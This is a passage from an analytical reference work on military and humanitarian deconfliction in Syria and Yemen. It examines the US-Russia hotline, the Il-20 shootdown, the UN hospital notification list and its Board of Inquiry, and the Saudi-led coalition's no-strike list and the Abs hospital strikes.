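The only call that stopped an attack went to the coalition when it was hitting the wrong people by mistake. The coalition learned of its mistake from the call and had every reason to stop. In the other cases, the attackers either knew roughly whom they were attacking or belonged to a force that was not on the line. CENTCOM's *Russian Strike Wounds Syrian Democratic Forces Troops* (2017), for example, describes the target of the September 2017 strike as a location known to the Russians.

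This sample overrepresents the line's failures, though, because a call that moves a Russian patrol out of the way of a coalition raid leaves no incident to record, and the two sides were talking every day. Weiss and Ng judge that the arrangements helped both militaries avoid the direct confrontation that neither wanted.

They also credit American firepower, and argue that Khasham taught Moscow a lesson. Lindberg's *A U.S. Battlefield Victory Against Russia's Little Green Men* goes further and treats the battle, along with a second clash averted in March 2018, as a new red line against irregular Russian forces. On this view, the phone line mattered mainly because the Americans used it to make threats that the Russians had reason to believe. That fits events on the ground better than events in the air, where crews on both sides also needed routine information about who was flying where.

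### The Il-20 and the length of a warning

Israel had a separate deconfliction arrangement with Russia because the Israeli air force often bombed Iranian and Hezbollah targets in Syria. On 17 September 2018, Israeli jets struck a site in coastal Latakia. Syrian air defences fired back, and one of their S-200 missiles brought down a Russian Il-20 reconnaissance plane, killing all 15 people on board.

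Russia's Defence Ministry blamed Israel for giving only one minute's warning, The Moscow Times (2018) reported. According to Rudaw, ministry spokesman Igor Konashenkov also said that an Israeli officer had given a misleading location for the strikes, which prevented Russian controllers from guiding the plane to safety, and that Israeli pilots had used the plane as cover from Syrian missiles. Israel denied this. An unnamed source in its military command told reporters that the warning came "much earlier than one minute ahead", Sputnik reported in *IDF Source Claims Israel Warned Russia Much Earlier Than Minute Before Airstrike* (2018). Israel also said its jets were nowhere near when the missile hit the plane.

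The time between the phone call and the explosion should be the easiest fact in the case to establish, because both sides could time it. A joint log or a shared recording would settle it. Without one, each government could give its own figure, and neither could prove the other wrong.

Even an agreed figure would not settle how much warning was enough. Israel presumably wanted to keep the interval short, since Russia was Syria's ally and might pass the warning to Syrian air defences. Konashenkov complained that Russia had sent 310 notifications through the arrangement and Israel only 25, according to Mogtimes' *Russia*. Those totals suggest that the two sides had different ideas of what the arrangement was for, though they do not show whether any given warning came in time.

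A longer warning would have helped only if the Russians had used it to move the Il-20 or to tell the Syrian gunners where it was. The gunners, who fired the missile, belonged to neither of the militaries on the call.

Major General Amikam Norkin, the head of the Israeli air force, flew to Moscow within days to present Israel's findings. The Israeli military said the two sides had stressed the continued use of the deconfliction mechanism, according to Israel Hayom's *Russia demands new Israeli inquiry into aircraft incident* (2018). The two sides still disagreed on the cause. On 23 September Konashenkov said the Israeli air force was "entirely" to blame, as Israel Hayom's *Russia blames Israel entirely for plane shot down over Syria* (2018) reported.

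### Threats to cut the line

Russia announced several times that it was suspending its line with the United States. The most serious case came in June 2017, after a US jet shot down a Syrian bomber near Tabqa. Russia suspended its air-safety memorandum with the United States and said its air defences would track and target any coalition aircraft west of the Euphrates. It also claimed that the coalition had not used the line before the shootdown, but the coalition said it had.

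Days later, a coalition spokesman hinted that the two sides were still talking, according to Task & Purpose's *US Coalition Hints It Might Still Be In Contact With Russian Forces*. Weiss and Ng found that the line never shut down, and Mattis told senators in April 2018 that it was "never interrupted".

Moscow risked little by announcing that it had suspended the line, but actually suspending it would have endangered Russian pilots. Russia kept only 30 to 40 combat aircraft in Syria and shared the skies with a much larger coalition. Both sides had agreed to keep the content of their conversations private, so Russian officers could keep answering the phone while their ministry said publicly that they had stopped. The Americans also needed discretion, since too much visible contact could look like the cooperation that Congress had banned. In the defence budget law for 2019, Congress clarified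 that the ban did not rule out talks to reduce the risk of conflict.

The line's survival is weak evidence of goodwill. Hamilton said Russian forces sometimes created dangerous situations to force a conversation on the line, a meeting, or a change in the agreed boundaries. In late 2017 Russian and Syrian aircraft crossed east of the Euphrates six to eight times a day despite the November agreement, and a coalition spokesman said pilots found it increasingly hard to tell deliberate baiting from honest mistakes. In September 2018 the Russians used the line to warn that they and the Syrian army planned to attack militants inside the security zone around al-Tanf, and the Americans responded with a live-fire exercise by US Marines.

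On 2 December 2024, less than a week before Assad's government fell, the Pentagon's spokesman, Major General Patrick Ryder, said that the coalition's commander had used the line because American and Russian forces were operating so close together (Meduza, *Pentagon says it used military hotline with Russia to communicate about developments*, 2024). Ryder declined to say what the two sides had discussed.

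## The UN's list of hospitals in Syria

UN officials emailed Russia the coordinates of hospitals in rebel-held Syria during the same period that American colonels were phoning the Russian base at Khmeimim. This humanitarian notification system gave Putin at least part of the list of places to avoid that he could not get from the Americans. By the end of 2019, Russian and Syrian forces had attacked notified sites dozens of times.

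OCHA started the system in September 2014, when the American-led coalition began bombing IS in Syria, and added Russia and Turkey when they joined the war, according to Aron Lund's 2019 report for The Century Foundation, an American think tank. Hamza's *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities* reprints much of a later UN inquiry that described how the system worked. OCHA forwarded coordinates to contacts in the coalition, Russia and Turkey exactly as the aid groups had written them. It did not write to the Syrian government, because it expected Russia to pass the information on, and it did not tell armed opposition groups at all. By late 2018 the list held 778 sites, compared with 64,000 on the list for Yemen.

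### Why doctors shared their coordinates

Many doctors refused for years to share their hospitals' locations. David Lillie, the head of the Syrian American Medical Society (SAMS), a charity that supports hospitals in opposition areas, told the UN Security Council's *8561st meeting* (2019) that staff feared local people would blame them if aircraft bombed a hospital after they had shared its position. Aid workers also assumed that whatever they told Russia would reach the Syrian government, which treated health care in opposition areas as a crime.

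In 2016, a UN representative asked Hamza al-Khatib, who ran the last hospital in besieged Aleppo, for its coordinates. The representative would not promise that the UN would blame Russia if aircraft then bombed the hospital, and al-Khatib refused to share the coordinates, according to the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *UN Fails to Acknowledge Own Failures in Hospital Attacks Inquiry*.

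The doctors changed their minds in 2018, after an offensive on eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. Attackers hit 13 health facilities there in 48 hours, and SAMS lost four colleagues. In April, twelve organisations running 60 clinics in the north-west joined the system. They still did not trust Moscow or Damascus, but Lillie said the doctors now expected attacks on their facilities whether or not they shared their coordinates, so they had little left to lose. SAMS said OCHA had assured the groups that it would monitor and report attacks, which they hoped would deter some of them. Days later, a bunker-busting bomb hit a hospital in Arbin and landed on a patient in the emergency room.

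Funding also pushed medical facilities to join. Munzer al-Khalil, who headed the health authority in Idlib, the last opposition-held province, told the New York Times that many donors would not support a facility outside the system. "Therefore, we did not have much of an option," he said. The interview appears in *The UN Failed to Save Hospitals in Syria*, Asharq Al-Awsat's reprint of the newspaper's investigation. Joining was officially voluntary, but a clinic that refused could lose the money it needed to pay its nurses and have to close.

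### Counting the strikes

In April 2019 a truce in the Idlib region collapsed, and the Syrian army attacked with Russian support. Between 2.5 and 3 million people lived in the region, which was dominated by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an armed group on the UN's terrorist list. Reports of bombed clinics began within days. SAMS knew of attacks on nine notified medical facilities by early June and 14 by late July.

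The most cited count comes from The New York Times, which compiled a list of 182 notified sites using data from five aid groups and public statements by others. Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of them "since April", all of them hospitals or clinics. Local journalists and aid groups had also recorded at least 69 attacks on notified sites since Russia entered the war in autumn 2015, and Russian or Syrian forces probably carried out nearly all of them.

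The 27 strikes took place over eight months from April to December 2019, not in 2020 as Just Security reports. The original Times article mentions a UN inquiry that the secretary-general set up in August 2019, and the latest events it covers are a Russian veto on 20 December and an offensive later that month. Just Security also misreports the Times's count of 69 attacks as 69 sites. A hospital bombed three times would count as three attacks.

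Both figures are probably too low, because The Times had only 182 of the notified sites to work from and nobody keeps a full record of strikes on aid groups that have given notice.

Notification did not keep these hospitals safe, since attackers hit 27 of the 182 on the list, about 15 percent. Judging whether it made them safer or less safe than they would otherwise have been requires a comparison group. If attackers hit 25 percent of similar unlisted clinics over the same eight months, the list might have protected people, whereas a rate of 5 percent would suggest that it put them in more danger. Neither the Times reporters nor anyone else had that figure.

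The closest available data come from the Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group linked to the opposition. Of the 24 medical facilities it recorded as attacked between 26 April and 24 May 2019, six had given their coordinates to OCHA. If about a quarter of the facilities in the area were on the list, attackers hit listed and unlisted facilities at about the same rate. But we can conclude little from these figures without knowing the total number of facilities in the area.

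Even complete figures would need careful interpretation, because clinics did not join the list at random. The groups that signed up in April 2018 did so because they expected to be bombed, so a higher rate of attacks on their clinics might only reflect the danger they already faced.

### The UN's Board of Inquiry

Mark Lowcock, the head of OCHA, publicly expressed growing doubt about the system. On 17 May 2019 he asked the Security Council why an aid group would give him a hospital's location "if that information is simply being used to target the hospital". In June he said he was not sure that the system was protecting anyone in Idlib. On 30 July, at the Security Council's *8589th meeting* (2019), he said he had concluded that it was not. He had asked Russia what it did with the coordinates and was still waiting for a proper explanation. OCHA had also sent the warring parties formal notes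 about six attacks on notified places or movements. Turkey replied formally, but Russia did not.

At the end of July, ten of the Council's 15 members delivered a formal petition demanding an investigation, which infuriated Russia, according to Al Arabiya's *UN refrains from directly blaming Russia for Syria hospital attacks* (2020). Secretary-General António Guterres announced a Board of Inquiry on 1 August. Outsiders would run this investigation, whereas the United States ran the inquiries after Kunduz and Deir ez-Zor, and the Saudi-led coalition investigated its own strikes in Yemen.

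The Board's task was limited to establishing the facts of seven incidents and recommending ways to avoid more of them. Guterres's spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, stressed in the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* that its report was "not a legal or judicial document". Guterres attributed the small number of incidents under review to the absence of UN personnel on the ground. The full 185-page report remained confidential when he released a summary on 6 April 2020.

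| Date (2019) | Site | Whom the Board thought responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April | Secondary school, Madiq Castle | Syrian government and/or its allies: "highly probable" |
| 3 May | Rakaya health centre | Syrian government: "highly probable" |
| 7 May | Kafr Nabutha health centre | Syrian government and its allies: "plausible" |
| 14 May | Nayrab Palestinian refugee camp, Aleppo | Opposition groups or Hayat Tahrir al-Sham: "probable" |
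| 26 May | National hospital, As-Suqaylabiyah | No conclusion |
| 4 July | Surgical hospital, Kafr Nobol | Syrian government and/or its allies: "highly probable" |
| 28 July | Child protection centre, Ariha | Syrian government and/or its allies: "highly probable" |

The Board dropped the As-Suqaylabiyah hospital from its conclusions because the UN had never sent the hospital's coordinates to the warring parties. The Garden Island carried a news report listing the other six verdicts.

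The summary does not name Russia as an attacker. Even for the "highly probable" cases, the Board said its evidence was not enough for a conclusive finding. When a reporter asked why the Board kept using this wording, Dujarric said its members had been unable to enter Syria and had worked from what they had.

That excuse is fair up to a point, because two allied air forces were flying over the same towns and are hard to tell apart from the ground. Physicians for Human Rights' *Illegal Attacks on Health Care in Syria* gives a running total of 608 attacks on medical facilities during the war, 236 of which the group could attribute only to Syrian or Russian forces. But the New York Times looked at the same seven incidents as the Board and blamed the Syrian air force for four, Russia for one and opposition forces for one, and found one unclear, as EA WorldView reported. Its reporters had flight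 logs and recordings of pilots talking during their missions. The Board could have named Russia in at least one case if it had obtained and trusted the same material.

The Rakaya centre stood in the middle of a village, and the Board received no indication of a military position nearby. On 1 May a barrel bomb fell about 100 metres away. Two days later an explosion 15 metres away wrecked the front of the building and closed it. In Ariha, which had not been attacked before that July, an air strike landed about 50 metres from the child protection centre, and another landed two or three metres from its front wall the next day. Both buildings were nearly empty because it was a Friday in one case and a weekend in the other, so the only casualty the Board described at either was a staff member with minor injuries.

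OCHA had emailed accurate coordinates for the sites at Rakaya, Kafr Nabutha and Ariha only to Russia, although its own rules also listed Turkey and the coalition as recipients. When a reporter asked whether OCHA had done this to catch Russia out, Dujarric said he did not believe so. The attack on the Nayrab camp killed eleven people, five of them young children. OCHA had given the camp's coordinates to Turkey and the coalition but not to Russia. The Board heard nothing to suggest that the opposition groups that probably fired on the camp had ever received them, so the list appears to have had no bearing on that attack.

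The Board found that OCHA had not consistently asked recipients to acknowledge what it sent them, and that its guidance did not explain how to measure coordinates or what would happen after a strike. It recommended that OCHA always ask for acknowledgements, notify opposition groups, and send the coordinates directly to the Syrian government unless an aid group objected for security reasons. It also suggested the name "Humanitarian Notification Mechanism", so that nobody would mistake the list for a substitute for the law.

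Some groups thought the Board had misunderstood the problem. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre argued that if the list had helped attackers find hospitals, sending it to more attackers would not help.

### Russia's rebuttal and withdrawal

At a press conference on 16 September 2019, Russia's ambassador to the UN, Vassily Nebenzia, said Russian reconnaissance had found "lots of instances of deliberate disinformation" in the list. He claimed that one supposed hospital was a weapons store, that other coordinates were up to ten kilometres out, and that the UN had supplied 12 false ones in July alone. A week later he told the Russian state news agency TASS that the inquiry must take Russia's evidence into account (*Russia’s UN envoy cautions that reports of air strikes against Idlib hospitals*).

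Physicians for Human Rights' *Russia's Syria Deception and Distraction Strategy Hits New Low* called the evidence "embarrassingly amateurish" and described some of it as random maps and a photograph of a room that could have been anywhere. The New York Times also found that some of Nebenzia's claims were false.

But he was right that the list contained errors. The Times found that at least three aid groups had submitted wrong coordinates. One had placed a health centre about 240 metres from where it stood. Another checked its records after the reporters' questions and found that the locations a pharmacist had logged were wrong for 14 of its 19 sites. OCHA had held that group's list for eight months without noticing. In September 2019, OCHA began plotting each location on a map and asking the aid group to confirm it before sending it on.

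These mistakes could excuse an accidental strike on a clinic listed at the wrong location, but not the strikes at Rakaya, Kafr Nabutha and Ariha, where the Board confirmed that Russia had the right coordinates. The mistakes also do not show that anybody lied, and it is hard to see what a hospital would gain by deliberately giving the wrong coordinates.

The charge of misuse was more serious, because a hospital can lose its protection if it is misused. On 16 July 2019 the Syrian government wrote to the UN that terrorists had taken over all 119 hospitals in Idlib province and that none was still civilian. Lowcock pointed out that one of the few hospitals the letter named, in Maarat al-Numan, had been operating since 2014 and was receiving UN support. The Board found that the Rakaya centre had also been treating patients. Moscow and Damascus simply denied hitting hospitals, and the Century Foundation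 noted in June 2019 that neither had offered evidence that fighters were misusing the sites or that anyone had given a warning before a strike.

Russia left the arrangement on 23 June 2020, eleven weeks after the Board's summary came out (OCHA note, quoted in Daily Sabah). Nebenzia accused opposition groups and terrorists of abusing the system "through their proxies" (RNZ, 2020). On 29 June, he repeated to the Security Council that terrorists were using some of the sites (TASS, *Some UN deconfliction system’s facilities in Syria used by terrorists*). He also said Russia would rely on its own target checks, which he said made attacks on civilian sites impossible (Sputnik, 2020).

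Russia's legal duties stayed the same, as OCHA pointed out in its note, but the aid groups lost a record they had been counting on. By the end of 2019, their leaders had told the Times that their one remaining hope was that the list would prevent Russia and Syria from pleading ignorance in a future trial. Hospitals that opened after June 2020 did not have that benefit.

### Whether the list served as a target list

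Al-Khalil believed that sharing the clinics' coordinates had led to "more bombing of medical facilities, and more precise bombing". Lowcock hinted at the same thing when he told the Council that many notified sites "are not hospitals" and had not come under attack. Al-Khatib believed his hospital in Aleppo survived because he refused to share its coordinates.

This evidence doesn't settle whether the list helped attackers find hospitals. The bombing of Idlib's clinics grew worse in April 2019, a year after most of them joined the list, when a large offensive began. That offensive would have brought more bombs with or without the list. Lowcock's observation shows that whoever chose the targets had a particular interest in hospitals, but the pattern would be the same if an air force had found the hospitals with its own drones. Al-Khatib's hospital is one case, with nothing to compare it to.

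There is also good evidence that the attackers did not need the list. Physicians for Human Rights counted 578 attacks on medical facilities between March 2011 and July 2019 and blamed 521 of them on the Syrian government and its allies. The first of these came more than three years before OCHA began collecting coordinates. The 48 hours of attacks in eastern Ghouta came before doctors there agreed to share their coordinates. Lillie said a third of the facilities attacked from the air in the 2019 offensive dated from before the war, so their locations were public knowledge. Fadi al-Dairi, who chaired an association of aid groups, told the Times he and others assumed the two governments could find hospitals on their own.

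The UN's list gave the wrong coordinates for a hospital that was bombed in May 2019. They pointed to an unrelated building about 765 metres to the north. The bombs hit the hospital, so in this case the attackers either found it some other way or used the list only as a rough guide.

The charge that the list helped attackers find hospitals is most believable for hidden ones. By 2018 many clinics in opposition areas had moved into basements or caves and taken down their red crescents, according to UN investigators cited by the Century Foundation. A drone would have trouble spotting such a clinic, but an entry in OCHA's spreadsheet would reveal its location. An investigator with the full list could test the charge fairly easily by comparing the attacks on each clinic before and after it joined, separating the hidden clinics from the old district hospitals, and plotting the craters against the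 list's wrong coordinates as well as the right ones. The Board included no such analysis in its published summary, and reported only that it could not tell whether the coordinates had ever reached the Syrian government.

So the accusation could be true of some sites, but it has not been proven for any. The list probably did little to protect or endanger most of the hospitals, since the two air forces could find them anyway.

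### When sharing makes sense

The aid groups had to decide without knowing any of this. In June 2019 a UN official, Trond Jensen, met them in Turkey and wrote afterwards of "a huge trust deficit". A month later the SAMS head of advocacy in Turkey argued in Aljumhuriya's *How the UN failed to save Syria's hospitals* (2019) that the UN should fix the system or abandon it. The groups still wanted OCHA to keep it open for those who chose to use it. The bitterness lasted, and in interviews for *The cascading impacts of attacks on health in Syria*, one physician recalled telling everyone that the sites were medical, "but we were regarded as enemies and then were attacked".

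A simple rule makes the choice clearer. It is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. Let p be the chance that the recipient is hostile, meaning that it would use the coordinates to attack. Let a be the fall in the risk of an accidental strike if the recipient is not hostile, and b the rise in the risk of a deliberate strike if it is. Sharing then reduces the clinic's risk by a with probability 1 − p and increases it by b with probability p. On balance it helps when (1 − p) × a is greater than p × b, which works out as:

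share if p is below a/(a + b)

If sharing its location with an honest air force cuts a clinic's yearly risk by 4 percentage points, and sharing it with a hostile one adds 6, the clinic should share only if it puts the probability of hostility below 4/(4 + 6), or 0.4. At a probability of 0.3, sharing lowers the overall risk by 1 point (2.8 minus 1.8), and at 0.5 it raises the risk by 1 point.

The size of b matters as much as the character of the recipient. An old district hospital is on every map, so a hostile air force learns almost nothing from its coordinates. Its b might be half a point, which raises the threshold to about 0.89. For a clinic in a cave, b might be 16 points, which lowers the threshold to 0.2. Urging both to join the UN's list on the same terms would therefore be bad advice for one of them.

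This also explains the doctors' odd decision to share in April 2018. The assault on eastern Ghouta must have raised their estimate of p, which should have made them less willing to share. But it also convinced them that the bombers would find them anyway, so b was close to zero and even a very suspicious doctor could reasonably share. If the record of notification deterred even a hostile commander a little, sharing would help whatever p was. SAMS was hoping for roughly this, but events over the following year gave it little encouragement.

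The rule ignores the donor who will stop paying and the neighbours who will blame the doctor. It also treats the recipient as one party, but in Syria p had to cover Russia and everyone Russia might tell. From September 2019, clinics could at least apply the rule to each recipient separately, because OCHA's revised procedure let an aid group name the parties that would receive its coordinates.

### Three problems of design

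In *Humanitarian Notification Systems & Intentional Attacks Against Hospitals* (Articles of War, Lieber Institute at West Point), the Stanford lawyers Allen Weiner and Bailey Ulbricht ask how to build a notification system when one of the parties may be attacking hospitals deliberately. They group the difficulties under purpose, distribution and vetting.

Deconfliction is usually meant to protect sites such as hospitals. An operator who wanted only protection could stop sharing locations with a party that bombs hospitals, or give it less precise ones. An operator who wanted accountability would instead keep sending that party exact coordinates and store proof that it received them. The aid groups in Idlib wanted both protection and accountability when they joined, but OCHA's system was badly set up for accountability because it did not always obtain acknowledgements. Weiner and Ulbricht also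 worry about neutrality. A warring party that expects the UN to use its emails as evidence may refuse to take part, and an aid group may not want to help accuse anyone.

Someone has to decide when a party should no longer receive the list, and after how many strikes. If OCHA decides, it takes sides. Weiner and Ulbricht suggest an independent panel of experts, or letting each aid group choose who gets its coordinates. The second option seems better because the people at risk make the choice and OCHA does not have to declare anyone guilty. It is also close to what OCHA began allowing in 2019. Guterres referred the question to three advisers under Jan Egeland, a Norwegian diplomat, according to the United Nations' *Independent Senior Advisory Panel on Humanitarian Deconfliction in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2021). Egeland had already told the New York Times that he thought the system lacked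 a "very loud, very noisy" investigation after each strike, so that the people carrying out strikes would expect consequences.

Vetting means checking that a notified hospital really is one. It would have been the best answer to Nebenzia, who could point to entries that nobody had verified. But an operator that certifies sites takes on some of the attacker's duty to check its targets, without an army's drones or intelligence staff. It would also have to keep checking, because fighters can move into a building the day after an inspector leaves. The UN had no staff of its own in Idlib, so it would have needed to find inspectors first.

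## The Saudi-led coalition's no-strike list in Yemen

The Saudi-led coalition in Yemen was more responsive than Russia, which never properly explained to OCHA what it did with the coordinates of hospitals in Idlib. The coalition's Evacuation and Humanitarian Operations Committee acknowledged notifications in writing, and the coalition drew on them for its no-strike list. MSF dealt with the committee directly instead of going through OCHA, and also received written acknowledgements. Coalition aircraft still bombed MSF sites, and the two sides then argued over what MSF had sent and what the coalition had agreed to.

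The coalition was fighting the Houthis, an armed movement that had seized the capital, Sanaa, in 2014. Most of the fighting ended with a truce in 2022. In August 2026 the UN's envoy, Hans Grundberg, warned that the risk of a return to large-scale war was the highest since the truce (Ruthven, 2026). If the air war resumes, aid groups will depend on the coalition's procedures again.

### Who was supposed to check the list

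The coalition added permanent locations to its no-strike list once it had accepted them, according to Global Observatory's *Improving “Notification” Critical to Safe Humanitarian Work*. Staff at the coalition's Joint Command held the list, along with the notices about aid convoys. The coalition never shared its rules of engagement with UN investigators, so the best description of how the list reached pilots comes from Lewis (2019), in *Promoting Civilian Protection during Security Assistance*. The US State Department had sent him to advise the coalition on reducing civilian harm.

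When planners prepared a strike in advance, the process included a check for protected sites. In a dynamic strike, the pilot chose the target in real time with someone on the ground, who lacked a military air controller's training and was sometimes impatient for the bomb to be dropped. The coalition's aircraft, like most modern strike aircraft, did not display the no-strike list in the cockpit. Pilots could check it only by calling headquarters, which the coalition did not require. The strikes that hit civilians or clinics tended to be dynamic.

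In OHCHR's *Situation of human rights in Yemen* (2018), experts appointed by the UN's human rights chief reviewed strikes that the coalition had defended as attacks on military targets. They had received what they called reliable information that field commanders making dynamic decisions "routinely failed to consult" the Joint Command staff who held the no-strike list. Some commanders may never have had access to the list.

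The experts limited this finding to the period that covered at least 25 of 28 cases, and said they did not know whether the practice had continued in 2017 and 2018. Just Security quotes the phrase without that limit. The experts did not name their sources, and the coalition answered none of their questions. But Lewis, who had worked through individual incidents with the coalition, describes the same gap and links it to several strikes on MSF hospitals in late 2015 and early 2016. The two accounts differ mainly on blame, since the experts say commanders neglected to consult the list, whereas Lewis says pilots were following a procedure that let them skip it.

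Phoning the coalition did not reliably prevent a strike when its forces had not checked the no-strike list. In December 2015, during an air attack on Taiz, MSF urgently asked its Saudi military contact to keep aircraft away from its clinic there. The coalition bombed the clinic anyway, Lewis recounts in his later study, although it was on the no-strike list and had a logo on its roof.

### The coalition's investigators

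In 2016, after American advice and British pressure, the coalition set up the Joint Incidents Assessment Team (JIAT) to examine strikes that had reportedly harmed civilians. Its members came from coalition countries, and its spokesman, Mansour al-Mansour, presented the findings at press conferences. The UN experts reviewed summaries of 71 cases. In 33 of them JIAT denied that the coalition had carried out the strike, in 24 it found a military target, and in ten it found an accident.

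These summaries may not match what the investigators concluded. American advisers who visited in September 2016 found JIAT's internal conclusions more detailed and self-critical than the press releases, which other Saudi officials had rewritten. The UN experts also heard that the Saudi foreign ministry had sometimes altered findings substantially. According to Lewis, the Saudi military had no established process for acting on JIAT's recommendations, so even good findings might not have led to changes.

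### The hospital in Abs, August 2016

At 3.40 p.m. on 15 August 2016, a coalition aircraft hit a car parked outside the emergency room of the hospital in Abs, a town in Hajjah governorate in north-west Yemen. MSF had supported the hospital since July 2015. The attack killed 19 people, including an MSF staff member, and injured 24.

According to MSF (2016), the car was a white Toyota taxi that had arrived about five minutes earlier with people reportedly wounded in air strikes about ten kilometres away. A guard had checked it at the gate and seen civilian clothes and no weapons. Medical staff had gone to fetch a stretcher when the bomb fell.

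MSF had sent the coalition the coordinates of Abs hospital at least every three months for a year. It sent them again on 10 August, five days before the strike, and sent a version that added a water tank the next day. The hospital had a two-by-five-metre logo on its roof, according to MSF's *Saudi-led airstrike on Abs hospital cannot be justified as "unintentional error"*.

When MSF's liaison officer in Djibouti reached the committee at 4.15, the committee said the Houthis had fired a rocket. At 4.51 a Saudi general called to say he was ordering the planes away. Six minutes later he told MSF that the target had been a moving vehicle that had entered the hospital compound.

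JIAT presented its findings in December. According to Arab News' *JIAT* (2016), its spokesman said the coalition had intelligence that Houthi leaders were meeting in Abs, and that an aircraft had struck a vehicle seen leaving the site. He called the vehicle a legitimate target and said it was near an "unidentified building" that turned out to be a hospital. Fox News reported that he said the hospital had no clear markings. JIAT recommended compensation and an apology. Neither report mentions a finding on whether the hospital was on the no-strike list.

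JIAT claimed that the pilot hit the car immediately after the earlier strikes. MSF replied that this could not be true because the car had been standing inside the compound for several minutes. It also objected that JIAT had counted only seven dead.

The coalition almost certainly knew the site was a hospital, because it had received the location that same week, but the pilot may well not have known. He was following a car, which a list of fixed sites cannot include. The list became relevant only when the car stopped at a protected place, which left about five minutes for someone to call headquarters and ask. The general's remark about the compound does not prove that the pilot knew what it was, because MSF had told the committee by then. But a pilot who sees a car drive through a gate and park outside a large building has good reason to ask what the building is, or to wait until the car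 leaves.

### The cholera centre in Abs, June 2018

At 5.45 a.m. on 11 June 2018, a coalition aircraft dropped one guided bomb on a cholera treatment centre that MSF had just built in Abs. The centre had not yet opened and nobody was hurt, but the bomb destroyed a ward. JIAT's account appears in the Saudi Press Agency's *JIAT Spokesman Holds Press Conference*. MSF gave its account in a statement to The Real News Network two days after the strike, and later in *Unacceptable investigation findings into Abs health centre bombing*.

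| | MSF | JIAT |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Sent the coordinates in writing at least 12 times, weekly for over two months; the committee acknowledged at least nine | The 12 letters were notices of MSF's movements, each for a set period; none asked for a place on the no-strike list |
| Markings | Three logos on the compound's roofs, one of MSF and two red crescents | None visible in satellite images from December 2017 and April 2018 or in the strike video; two visible on neighbouring roofs on 30 June |
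| Target | A medical building in a compound that only MSF used | A warehouse that a source in Yemen had described as a Houthi weapons store |
| Responsibility | The coalition's alone | An "unintended error" by the coalition, but MSF had also broken the law by not registering the site |

Both accounts of the notification could be true. OCHA's system in Yemen handled movements and permanent sites separately. If the committee treated MSF's letters the same way, the officers handling them could have acknowledged the centre's coordinates every week without passing them to whoever kept the no-strike list. MSF answered JIAT by pointing to the 12 letters, and did not claim to have separately asked for the centre to be listed.

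That would explain the error but not excuse it. JIAT cited Article 12(3) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions against MSF, but that article only invites warring parties to notify each other of their medical units, and they must respect those units even without notice. The UN experts had already rejected this kind of argument in 2018. After a strike on a World Food Programme convoy, JIAT had blamed the officials in charge for not sending the convoy's timings. The experts replied that the coalition was responsible for identifying its targets, and that aid groups did not have to identify what it should spare.

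JIAT's evidence on the markings is weak. Its last satellite image before the strike was taken ten weeks earlier, at about the time MSF began sending the coordinates, so someone could have painted the roofs afterwards. Just Security's *Saudi Coalition “Admission” of Error in Bombing Cholera Treatment Center* cites a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat who found the red crescents in satellite images. The aircraft's video would better show what the crew could see, but MSF had only JIAT's description of it.

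JIAT also conceded that the coalition's intelligence staff had acted in haste and "did not complete the necessary procedures", but did not say which ones they had skipped. If the centre really was missing from the list, checking the list would not have protected it. Someone would have had to test the informant's story, for instance by asking MSF what it kept in the building.

### Two sets of records

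The dispute became public before anyone had investigated. On 13 June the Saudi embassy in Washington tweeted a fax from an MSF administrator in Djibouti, dated the day of the strike. The embassy said the fax showed MSF admitting that it had failed to update its coordinates. MSF confirmed that the fax was real but said it was based on "premature and incomplete information". MSF's paperwork was therefore not entirely consistent, and the administrator had probably conceded something that colleagues withdrew after checking the files.

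The embassy had addressed the tweet to Chris Murphy, a US senator who opposed American support for the coalition, and had also emailed its account to members of Congress. Murphy replied with MSF's figures of 12 letters and nine acknowledgements. Congress was debating conditions on American help for the air war, so its members had to decide which account to believe without access to either side's files.

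MSF had its letters and the replies, while the coalition had the no-strike list, the mission reports and the video. Because MSF had not gone through OCHA, no outside party could confirm what it had sent. A single log that neither side could alter, like the one planned for the prototype Stanford described, would have shown when each message arrived and how the committee classified it.

A log would have helped less in settling what the messages meant. Both sides accepted that there were 12 letters and still drew opposite conclusions. They needed to have agreed beforehand on what an acknowledgement committed the coalition to do.

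The coalition's own investigators, the Joint Incidents Assessment Team (JIAT), could not easily settle the matter either, because aid groups had little reason to trust them. Human Rights Watch compared JIAT's conclusions with its own research on 17 strikes and found factual and legal discrepancies. JIAT could also take years to announce a finding. A projectile killed six people at Shiara hospital, another MSF-supported site, in January 2016, but JIAT did not announce its finding of a malfunction until October 2019 and, according to MSF, released no written report. Like the UN's Board of Inquiry on Syria, the UN experts on Yemen had to work without the attacker's files.

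### MSF leaves and comes back

On 18 August 2016, three days after the strike on the hospital in Abs, MSF announced that it was withdrawing its teams from six hospitals in Hajjah and Saada governorates. It kept sending Abs fuel and medicines and paying bonuses to health ministry staff, but patients were afraid to come. The hospital stood empty for 11 days. After it partly reopened, the emergency room received two to four cases a day, down from at least 35 in July. On 29 August a woman about to give birth heard a plane and ran out of the building.

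The withdrawal gave MSF some leverage. By late September it called the coalition's response encouraging. The coalition had investigated quickly, offered to go over the results with MSF and promised specific reforms. That goodwill ended with JIAT's press conference in December, which MSF said did not reflect its conversations in Saudi Arabia.

MSF says it was nevertheless working in Abs again by June 2018, when it froze its activities there after the cholera centre was bombed. It had never accepted JIAT's explanation of the first strike, so it probably returned more because patients needed care than because it trusted the coalition again. By June 2018 it was also sending coordinates weekly rather than every few months.

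### "Largely effective"

The head of OCHA has described the notification system in Yemen as "largely effective", according to Global Observatory. In May 2019 Mark Lowcock, then head of OCHA, told the Security Council that deconfliction with the coalition was "a key enabler" of aid across the country. He cited a UN mission that had just travelled with the coalition's help from Aden to the Red Sea Mills, a grain store in Hudaydah, according to a United Nations transcript. That same month, he asked the Council why anyone should give coordinates to the forces bombing Idlib in Syria.

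The trip is good evidence that notification helped aid workers travel, but weak evidence that the list prevented strikes on buildings, because the coalition knew about this mission and had strong reason to protect it.

A low number of strikes on listed sites would also be weak evidence that the list worked. If coalition aircraft had hit a hypothetical 100 of the 64,000 listed sites, more than 99.8 percent would have escaped, but most of those were presumably never near a target and would have escaped without a list. Lewis found that the share of coalition operations that harmed civilians rose from 8.2 percent in 2016 to 14.6 percent in 2018. Those figures include harm at homes and markets that nobody had notified, however, so they do not measure how well the list worked.

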